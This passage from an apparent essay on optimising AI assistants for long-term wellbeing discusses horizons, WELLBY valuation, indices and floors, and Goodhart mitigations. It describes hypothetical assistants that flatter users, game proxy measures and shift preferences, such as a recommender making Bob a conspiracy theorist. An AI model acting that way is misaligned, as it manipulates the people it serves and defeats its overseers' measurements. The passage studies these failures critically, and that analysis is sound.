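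Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff later found a similar pattern for teachers who raise their pupils' test scores. Their study used ordinary school records, so pupils with better teachers may have differed from the start. The economist Jesse Rothstein repeated the analysis with data from North Carolina and found that the long-run results depended on which background differences he adjusted for. He concluded that the results couldn't support strong claims, but Chetty and his co-authors disputed this.

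Random assignment makes the evidence from Project STAR stronger, but that evidence doesn't mean that every effect that fades will return. In the job-training programme, the effect on employment itself shrank, and employment was the outcome that mattered. A company whose tutoring app produces a short-lived gain in test scores can't assume that the app has taught perseverance. It would have to measure perseverance, for instance by timing how long students keep working on a hard problem without help.

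### How long to wait

The *horizon* is how long a company waits after an action to judge its result. The choice of horizon depends partly on how much weight later benefits should get, and a longer one isn't automatically better.

Developers who train a system by reinforcement learning often multiply each later reward by a *discount factor*, which makes distant rewards count for less. With a factor of 0.99 per day, a reward tomorrow counts for 99% as much as one today, but a reward in three years is multiplied by 0.99 to the power of 1,095. If the café left the nurse £60,000 richer by then, the gain would count for about £1 now, so the system would have almost no incentive to take it into account. At a more ordinary discount rate of 3% a year, the same gain would count for about £55,000.

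There are good reasons to discount later benefits somewhat, since the nurse could invest money she has today and may not live to enjoy a distant benefit. Giving less weight to her happiness just because it comes later is harder to justify. The company's own discount rate is a poor guide in either case, because it reflects how soon investors want their money back rather than what is good for the nurse.

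People also drop out of long studies. Suppose a company starts with 25,600 people in each arm, enough to detect a gain of 0.05 points in life satisfaction, and loses 3% of those remaining each month. After three years, about 8,500 are left in each arm, and the smallest gain it can reliably detect is almost 0.09 points. The results will also look too good if the people who drop out are mostly those whose finances have collapsed. Short experiments can have a related problem, because they include more heavy users than occasional ones, who may not open the app during the test.

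AI models also change much faster than people's lives. A three-year trial that began in autumn 2023, when the Turkish students were practising with GPT-4, would have finished in autumn 2026 with a result about a model that few people still use. A long trial of one version is therefore weak evidence about which version to release next.

Such a trial can still show which early signals predict later outcomes. If an unaided quiz after one week predicts exam results after a year, the company can use the quiz to judge later models. Athey and colleagues propose a public library that would record, for many kinds of programme, the smallest set of early outcomes that predicted the long-term effect. This could save each AI company from waiting years for its own evidence. But the entries would need regular checks, because a signal that worked for tutors that answer questions might fail for agents that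 do the homework.

### When the product changes what people want

A long horizon also gives a product time to change its users' preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her satisfaction might learn that calming her worries about her health pleases her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up truly satisfied, but she might have been horrified if she had known at the start what the assistant would do.

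Carroll and colleagues use a second example to show how the horizon affects what a system learns. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if a recommender shows him some, he will come to want more. Suppose leaving him alone scores 0, the first conspiracy theory scores −100 because he still dislikes them, and each later one scores +100. A system that looks only one step ahead will leave him alone. Over three steps, showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, so a system that looks three steps ahead will turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

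A short horizon still allows some kinds of harmful influence. Clickbait scores well immediately but makes people trust the recommendations less later, so only a system with a longer horizon is rewarded for avoiding it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Extending the horizon can reveal the delayed harms of some kinds of influence, but it can also make other kinds possible or more rewarding.

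A company might instead try to decide whose judgement should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find problems with all of them. Five of them show the main difficulties:

| Whose judgement counts | Why it seems reasonable | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user at each moment | She is the one living through it | The system can gain by changing what she wants |
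| The user at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | The system can override everything she wanted before |
| The user at the start | The system seems to have no reason to change her | It may hold her to wishes that she would have outgrown |
| The user as she would have become without the system | Her preferences can develop naturally | The system can't help her develop better ones |
| Every version of the user she could become | All of them must be at least as well off as without the system | Often the only acceptable option is to do nothing |

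Respecting someone's original wishes can also make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that followed his original ambition would push him to become a poet and remain one.

These examples are deliberately simple, and real preferences don't change according to a fixed rule after one video. But the problem affects any measure that relies on a person's own judgement, including life satisfaction. Asking users about regret only partly solves it. It can identify people who resent the hours they lost to an app, but Bob will not regret becoming a conspiracy theorist as long as he remains one.

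Influence can also be the purpose of a product. People go to a tutor or therapist partly to change how they think, and some are glad to come to want things they used to dislike. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematical model can describe a welcome change or a disturbing one, depending on the story that goes with it. A company therefore can't work out which kinds of influence are legitimate from the data alone, and needs some view of its own.

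A company can at least measure how much its product changes people's preferences. It could randomly assign people to use the product or go without it, then ask both groups what they hope to achieve, at the start and again a year later. Suppose 60% of the control group still want to learn Spanish after a year, compared with 30% of those whose assistant translates everything for them. Because assignment was random, the company could conclude that the assistant had caused many people to give up the goal. Some of them may have found better uses for their time, while others may have lost confidence that they could learn. To find out which, the company would have to ask them why they gave up, and their answers might also reflect what the assistant had told them.

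## Combining measures and limiting their use

Suppose a company tests two versions of a tutoring app. The strict version makes students attempt each problem before it helps, while the easy version explains the solution as soon as they ask. Students learn more from the strict version, but it frustrates them, and they end the year slightly less satisfied with their lives. To choose between the two, the company has to decide how much extra learning justifies a given loss of satisfaction.

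### What a point of life satisfaction is worth

The UK Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) recommends valuing one WELLBY, a one-point increase in life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year, at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. If a trial found that a policy raised satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, officials would count a benefit of £2,600 per person in each year. *Social impact made simpler* (2024), by the consultancy State of Life, reports that inflation had raised the value of a WELLBY to £15,300 by late 2024.

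The bottom of the range is meant to be consistent with the value that the government already put on a year of life in full health. The UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* explains that the top comes from research on what people would pay for higher life satisfaction. Frijters and Krekel (2022) convert a healthy year into WELLBYs. A very healthy person typically rates their life satisfaction at about 8, and people are indifferent between living and not living at about 2, although the Treasury uses 1. A healthy year is therefore worth six or seven WELLBYs, or £60,000 or £70,000 at £10,000 each.

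The price also depends on the method. Researchers often convert satisfaction into money using the effect of income on satisfaction, but this relies on a ratio between survey effects, and such ratios are fragile. In a study that HM Treasury describes, the WELLBY estimate of the harm from sewage flooding a home was about £145,000. The estimate from a survey that asked customers about a hypothetical flood was about £102,000. People who have never had such a flood may underestimate how bad it is, but the difference may also come from the methods themselves.

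Now suppose the strict version of the tutoring app lowers life satisfaction by 0.05 points for a year. At £13,000 per WELLBY, that costs £650 per student. Suppose also, and this is only an assumption, that the extra learning adds £50 a year to each student's earnings for 20 years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, those earnings are worth £744 today, so the strict version comes out £94 ahead. The result changes easily:

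| Assumption | Value of the learning | Cost of lower satisfaction | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | £744 | £650 | Strict |
| A WELLBY is worth £16,000 | £744 | £800 | Easy |
| Satisfaction is lower for only five months | £744 | £271 | Strict |
| Satisfaction is lower for two years | £744 | £1,300 | Easy |
| Students will earn half the national median | £1,832 | £650 | Strict |
| Students will earn twice the national median | £302 | £650 | Easy |

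The last two rows use a weight from the UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), a guide to comparing ways of spending public money. An extra pound matters more to someone with less, so officials can multiply a group's gains in income by

(national median income / the group's median income)^1.3

The weight is about 2.46 for people on half the median income and 0.41 for people on twice the median. I applied it only to earnings, because a WELLBY has the same value whoever gets it.

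Nobody knows whether £50 a year is right, so it may be more useful to calculate how much the learning must be worth for the strict version to be the better choice. The break-even figure is £650 per student. The Green Book calls this a *switching value* and recommends asking whether past evidence makes it likely.

Earnings also measure only part of what learning is worth, because they leave out the value of understanding something for its own sake. If the company surveys the same students again at 35, their life satisfaction will already reflect some of the extra income, so adding earnings to life satisfaction would count that part twice.

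The Green Book tells British officials to consider risks, effects on different groups and anything they could not price, and they don't have to choose the option with the best ratio of benefits to costs. A training algorithm doesn't weigh these other factors. If a company builds the £13,000 value of satisfaction into a reward, the system will trade satisfaction for money at that rate wherever it can, including in cases nobody considered when setting the value.

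### One index or a floor for each good

An *index* combines several goods into one number, so a large gain in one can make up for a loss in another. A *floor* is a limit below which one good must not fall, whatever happens to the others. The table shows two imaginary updates to an assistant, with each effect in standard deviations:

| | Happiness | Knowledge | Financial security | Index with equal weights |
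|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version F | −0.10 | +0.30 | +0.01 | +0.07 |
| Version G | +0.02 | +0.05 | +0.02 | +0.03 |

With equal weights, F wins easily. If the company gives happiness more weight and splits the rest equally between the other two measures, F still wins until happiness has half of the total weight. But if the company rejects any version that lowers happiness by more than 0.02, F fails and G wins, however much people learn from F.

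Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose both combining measures and limiting their use. Their index is a weighted sum of physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. The change in the index divided by the resources spent is the *Return on Flourishing*. Besides a positive return, approval requires that no important dimension fall below an agreed threshold, that no group suffer an unacceptable loss, that the result hold under reasonable changes to the weights and measures, and that no feasible alternative do better.

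They illustrate this with an imaginary firm where AI raises output by 15% and cuts errors by 12%, but workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. An ordinary business case would count this as a success. Under their rules, the firm would have to redesign the work, for instance by offering retraining or sharing the gains through higher pay. They similarly object to the WELLBY because one summary score can hide a loss in part of a person's life.

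Multiplying scores instead of adding them is a compromise between an ordinary index and strict floors. Suppose one version scores 90, 90 and 10 out of 100 on three goods, and another scores 60 on all of them. The uneven version scores higher on an ordinary average, with 63 against 60. But its *geometric mean*, the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, is only 43, while the other version's is 60. Ruan and colleagues describe a benchmark that combines seven dimensions of flourishing in this way, though it grades what models write, not how their users' lives go.

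Floors have drawbacks too. When there are many, a harmless version will often fail one by chance. If it has a 5% chance of appearing to breach any single floor, and the errors are independent, it will fail at least one of six floors 26% of the time. If the company applies the six floors separately to five groups of users, that rises to 79%. A small trial can also easily miss a real loss.

A floor also protects only the goods that somebody has listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about omitted goods still applies to the rest, and a system that optimises hard may push each protected good down to its floor. In the earlier example of the user learning Spanish, a floor of two hours a week with friends would have kept her welfare at its peak, while six minutes would have been nearly useless. Choosing a floor is as much a value judgement as choosing weights.

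Ruan and colleagues say that Return on Flourishing is not a ready-made reward function and that nobody has yet validated it in a field trial. But they also suggest adding the flourishing index to profit or engagement in an AI system's objective, with more weight on flourishing as AI makes goods abundant. That proposal needs much stronger evidence than Return on Flourishing itself. Return on Flourishing would also be a poor target because it divides the gain in the index by the cost. A change that costs £1 and raises the index by 0.01 therefore beats one that costs £20 and raises it by 0.10, even though the more expensive change does ten times as much good.

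### Relieving the pressure on a measure

Weighting the measures better doesn't stop a system from exploiting errors in them. A company can reduce that risk by optimising the measures less, or by checking the result with a measure the system was not optimising.

A *constraint* sets a limit on a behaviour while the system optimises something else. For example, a company could train an assistant to be helpful on condition that it endorses mistaken claims in no more than 2% of test conversations. A constraint only covers harms that somebody has thought to measure. Training the assistant to meet the limit may also teach it kinds of flattery that the test doesn't detect.

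*Stopping early* means ending the optimisation while the true outcome is probably still improving. For picking the best of *n* answers, Gao and colleagues found a curve that relates the true outcome to *d*, a measure of how far the answers have moved. On that curve, a company that stops at half the best value of *d* still gets three quarters of the greatest possible gain. One that goes to two and a half times the best value makes the true outcome worse than it was at the start, by more than the greatest possible gain. So a company that can't locate the peak should err on the side of stopping too soon.

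*Quantilisation*, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, means choosing at random among high-scoring options instead of always taking the top one. In the earlier case where one answer in 1,000 is worthless but gets the top score, worthless answers make up 1% of the top tenth, so a system that picks at random from that tenth has only a 1% chance of choosing one. Picking from the top tenth makes any kind of bad answer at most ten times as common as it is among all answers.

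Choosing at random from the top tenth of answers gives a smaller gain than choosing the highest-scoring one. If scores follow a bell curve, the average answer in the top tenth is about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 1,000 is about 3.2 above it. The method also relies on ordinary answers being fairly safe. If most of them already flatter the user, most of the top tenth probably will too. A 1% failure rate would still mean a million worthless answers in 100 million conversations.

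A *held-out measure* is one that the company never uses in training, such as the separate exam it would use to decide when to stop training a tutor. But the measure loses its independence if the company keeps using it to choose between versions. Suppose a bad version has a 5% chance of passing the held-out test by luck. If the company tests 20 bad versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. A held-out measure is also little help if flattery raises it along with the ratings.

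*Changing the measure* makes it harder for a system to learn the peculiarities of any one test. The company could draw new exam questions each term or switch between wellbeing questionnaires. This makes one year's results hard to compare with the last, as happened in the American school district whose scores fell when it changed tests. The company can link the old and new tests by using both for one term, but this costs more and gives the system longer to adapt to the old one.

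*Independent measurement* means that someone with no stake in the result collects the data. A university could survey users about their lives without mentioning the assistant, and publish the results whatever they were. This reduces the company's temptation to pick flattering questions, and perhaps the users' wish to please the company. Independent measurement is slower, and the university may depend on the company for access or funding. The assistant could also still change what users believe about their lives, which would affect their answers to the university's survey.

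### An optional mode for long-term wellbeing

In a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Anderson and colleagues argue that AI companies should offer at least one widely available mode optimised for long-term wellbeing. The mode would be off by default and intended for relationships, difficult decisions and personal goals. Users could also choose between a *concierge* who carries out requests, a *collaborator* who thinks with them and a *coach* who challenges them. Anderson and colleagues still consider preference-based training a reasonable default for tasks such as coding and summarising.

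Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

- *Markers in single replies.* A grader checks whether a reply does something that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty, inviting her to consider another person's view, or offering sympathy without endorsing her account.
- *Predicted outcomes.* A second model reads an unfinished conversation and predicts how it will turn out. The assistant gets a reward when the prediction improves and a penalty when it gets worse.
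- *Compared trajectories.* The company follows users up and trains the assistant to prefer whole conversations that led to less regret or greater clarity.

The markers are easy to collect, but they are another proxy. An assistant could invite the user to consider her partner's view in every reply without helping her. Anderson and colleagues accept that researchers would first have to check the markers against outcomes that matter.

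Predicted outcomes help assign credit to individual replies. Suppose the model gives the nurse a 40% chance of being glad about her decision, rising to 55% after the assistant asks about the rent and falling to 50% after it praises the café's name. The two replies receive rewards of +15 and −5. These rewards add up to the final prediction minus the first, so the assistant can't gain more reward by repeatedly raising and lowering the prediction. This technique, called *potential-based shaping*, spreads a reward over a conversation without changing which behaviour is best. It doesn't tell the company what the reward should be, as Anderson and colleagues note. If the company never measures the actual outcome, the assistant only learns to raise the model's predictions.

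Comparing trajectories comes closest to what the company wants to know, but each comparison carries very little information. Suppose a better assistant raises users' life satisfaction by 0.05 points relative to a worse one, and answers have a standard deviation of 2 points. A user with the better assistant will give a higher answer than a user with the worse one only about 50.7% of the time. Answers about regret over one decision might differ more. If the better assistant improved them by half a point, the comparison would be right about 57% of the time. A model can learn from labels this noisy, but it needs many of them, and each one takes weeks to collect.

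Anderson and colleagues answer the objection that long-term outcomes are too hard to measure by noting that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which also affect people's lives and which hardly anyone audits. This is a good argument for measuring long-term outcomes in trials, but a weaker one for training on them, because a new proxy isn't safe just because existing ones are bad. Since people who turn on a wellbeing mode differ from those who don't, the company could give the mode to a random half of the people who ask for it and make the others wait.

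To protect privacy, Anderson and colleagues propose that companies collect as little data as possible, with users' consent. This works well for choosing between versions of the assistant, because a university could hold everyone's answers and give the company only the average for each version. Protecting privacy is harder during training, when the company has to connect what someone said in a conversation with how her life went afterwards. Anderson and colleagues also want the assistant to watch for signs such as lost sleep, growing distress and reliance on it for ordinary decisions. This could protect people in serious trouble, but it requires the close observation that the privacy objection is about.

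They answer the charge of paternalism by saying that users choose the mode, see brief reasons when the assistant disagrees, and can overrule it or switch it off. They admit that defaults and labels can still steer people. A more serious difficulty is that someone who most needs a challenge may be the first to turn the coach off, so the off switch respects users' freedom but weakens their protection. One option is to let users decide in advance that switching off takes a day, as some people ask a friend to hold their cigarettes. Even then, the company would be putting a user's earlier decision ahead of what they want now.

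### Flourishing that users define

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues make a broader proposal in *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper by researchers at several universities and at companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that most work on AI safety tries to prevent harm, and that a system can pass every safety test without doing people much good. Under *positive alignment*, developers would also aim to support human and ecological flourishing at every stage, from choosing training data to designing how an assistant remembers its users.

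Laukkonen and colleagues are wary of giving an assistant a single target, such as happiness or productivity. Maximising it could distort a person's life, because good lives may include struggle, moral conflict and sometimes suffering. They therefore argue that people and communities should define flourishing for themselves, and that many institutions should oversee the systems instead of one. They also distinguish guidance that a user has authorised from goals that someone imposes on her, but leave open when an assistant may, for the sake of a user's long-term good, resist what she asks for.

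The three proposals differ mainly in who sets the goal:

| Proposal | Who sets the goal | What it would measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing mode (Anderson and colleagues) | The company, for users who opt in | Regret, clarity and progress after conversations | Slow, noisy and private data |
| Flourishing metrics (Ruan and colleagues) | Organisations and the people affected | Six dimensions, with floors | Choosing weights and floors |
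| Positive alignment (Laukkonen and colleagues) | Users and communities | Long-term growth, with early markers | Comparing people with different goals |

Letting users define the goal is attractive, but it makes versions of an assistant harder to compare. One user may want to write a novel and another to spend less time at work. The company could count how many users reach their goals, but an assistant optimised for that count could raise it by encouraging users to choose easier goals.

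Because long studies are difficult, Laukkonen and colleagues also suggest early markers. One is whether a user feels more autonomous, competent and connected to others. Another, which they call *scaffolded success*, is whether the assistant helps someone finish a task and learn to do it alone. Scaffolded success is more promising because the company can test it by taking the assistant away. Feeling competent is much less reliable, as the Harvard physics experiment showed.

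### Doing without a fixed objective

Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for the right welfare objective. *If We Succeed* (2022), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argues that nobody can write down human objectives completely and correctly, so a capable machine that pursues a fixed version of them will eventually do harm. He wants machines to pursue what people want while remaining uncertain about what that is. In his *assistance games*, a person knows her own preferences, and the machine starts with a range of guesses about them, which it revises as it observes what she says and does.

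This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to ask. Suppose an assistant could transfer the nurse's £20,000 to the café. It estimates a 60% chance that the transfer would make her better off by 10 units and a 40% chance that it would make her worse off by 20. Transferring the money without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If she knows what is good for her, asking first has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she will refuse whenever the transfer would harm her. Asking is still the best choice if interrupting her reduces that value by 1. The assistant would then stop asking only once it was more than 95% sure that the transfer would benefit her.

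Russell reports similar results for more general cases. Under some assumptions, a machine that is uncertain about its objective has an incentive to let people switch it off, and it avoids changing things of unknown value. This is an advantage over a system trained to raise life satisfaction, which has no reason to treat its target as uncertain.

But the machine's decisions depend on the quality of its evidence about people. If the nurse would approve half of the harmful transfers, asking is worth only 1 unit after accounting for the interruption. If she would approve all of them, asking is worth −3, and the assistant should do nothing. Russell accepts that people's actions often fail to reflect what they want. For example, someone who loses a game of chess didn't necessarily want to lose. He also notes that preferences change, that a machine might alter people's preferences to make them easier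 to satisfy, and that there is no settled way to weigh one person's preferences against another's.

An assistant that treats a thumbs-up as good evidence of what people want will learn to flatter them, however uncertain it was at the start. Russell points out that uncertainty that no evidence can reduce is equivalent to a fixed, average objective. His approach depends on people continuing to provide information, and someone has to find out how reliable that information is. A company could ask users a month later whether they stand by the choices they approved, and use independent tests or bank records to check how those choices turned out. It would also have to compare users with a control group to see whether the assistant had changed what they wanted.

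Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, as summarised by Laukkonen and colleagues, argue that preferences leave out much of what people value and aren't enough to decide which wishes an assistant should serve. They propose that an assistant instead follow standards that suit its role, as we expect of a doctor or a teacher. A financial adviser, for example, should ask about a client's debts and explain the risks before the client invests. By this standard, version B's questions about the café are better than version A's praise.

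A reviewer can check such standards on the day of the conversation, without waiting three years for the café to succeed or fail. The standards also limit what the assistant may do to raise a score. But people have to agree on them, and an adviser can follow them without helping the client, for example by explaining every risk in language the client doesn't understand. The company would have to measure how consistently reviewers judge the same conversation, whether clients understood the advice, and whether people whose assistant follows the standards end up better off than those whose assistant does not.
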